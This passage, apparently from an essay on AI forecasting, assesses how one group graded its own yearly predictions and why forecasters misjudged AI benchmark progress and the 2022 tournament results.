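- A small image-recognition model was supposed to match the best accuracy, 90.88%. It got a hit for "almost" matching it, with 89.53%.
- Audio tools were supposed to attract 100,000 developers. The evidence for the hit is that two companies each claimed over a million users.
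- A large AI company was supposed to acquire or build a chip company. A note on this hit says that the 2024 edition had "broadened" the wording.

The last example seems to conflict with the authors' promise never to edit a prediction after publishing it. If all three were counted as misses, the strict hit rate would fall from 48% to 43%. The partials were also graded inconsistently. The authors predicted an investigation into the misuse of generative AI in the 2024 American election and graded it a partial, commenting "Not yet, but there's still time." Other predictions that had "not yet" come true were graded as misses.

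By a rough count, five of the 69 were null predictions, meaning predictions that something would not happen or would not change much. Four of the five were hits and the other was a partial. One of the five was that NVIDIA would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm. The authors acknowledge that they could score better by predicting that nothing unusual would happen, but say they prefer predictions that are "wrong in an informative way."

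They blame most of their misses on timing. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, which they marked as a miss and now describe as overtaken by events. McLau's forecast about the Millennium problems failed in the same way. Deadlines are meant to expose such errors, but a prediction that misses by a few months can still be more accurate about AI than one that holds because of Clay's two-year rule.

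### Why people misjudged the thresholds

Many forecasters did not extend the trend. Epoch AI found this in the written reasons for low Cybench forecasts, where people said the tasks looked hard but did not explain how they chose their numbers. But extending a trend can mislead when the last point is unusual. Many people overreacted to o3's jump on FrontierMath, including the person who wrote Epoch AI's analysis, who in May 2025 had expected scores to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year.

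Other forecasters misjudged the test. Cautious forecasters thought OSWorld would require models to understand screenshots, but a program can do many of the tasks without them. The difficulty ratings on FrontierMath were also a poor guide, partly because models can sometimes guess an answer without a full argument. On RE-Bench, a few people forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the organisers' estimated maximums for the seven problems. These are versions of Barnett's mistake, and reading the test's documentation would have prevented some of them.

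It is also possible that people choose benchmarks for forecasting questions because the scores are about to move. A test makes a dull question if every model passes it or if nobody expects progress on it for decades. The interesting tests are also the ones AI companies work on, and some companies have staff whose job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified. If this is right, forecasters could underestimate progress on the chosen benchmarks without underestimating AI progress in general. The evidence is thin, though, and SWE-bench Verified is the one benchmark in the 2025 survey where the median forecast was too high. A proper test would need forecasts on a random sample of tasks.

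The direction of the error also depends on who is forecasting. Most of the public predictions about 2025 that jessicata graded overestimated AI, while the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated it. jessicata points out that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect AI to be impressive. Sceptics who expect little to happen have less reason to say so publicly.

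### How many separate results are there?

Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey rise together, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying ability. Forecasting all five roughly right may therefore be closer to one success than to five.

For each of the four AI results from the 2022 tournament, dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio between 2.2 and 3.7. If the results were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. If a single surge in progress caused all four, they would provide little more evidence than one result, favouring the experts' view by about 3 to 1.

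Short-term accuracy has not yet shown whose long-term views to trust. The AI Futures Project remarked that the accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest human-level machine intelligence in 2030, the respondents' median date. But respondents who expected it later did slightly better on the benchmarks, though the difference was small enough to be chance. Some people expect a long wait because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work, so they can forecast rapid gains on tests without changing their dates. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was also almost uncorrelated with beliefs about the risk of human extinction.

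More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030. On one of them, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%.
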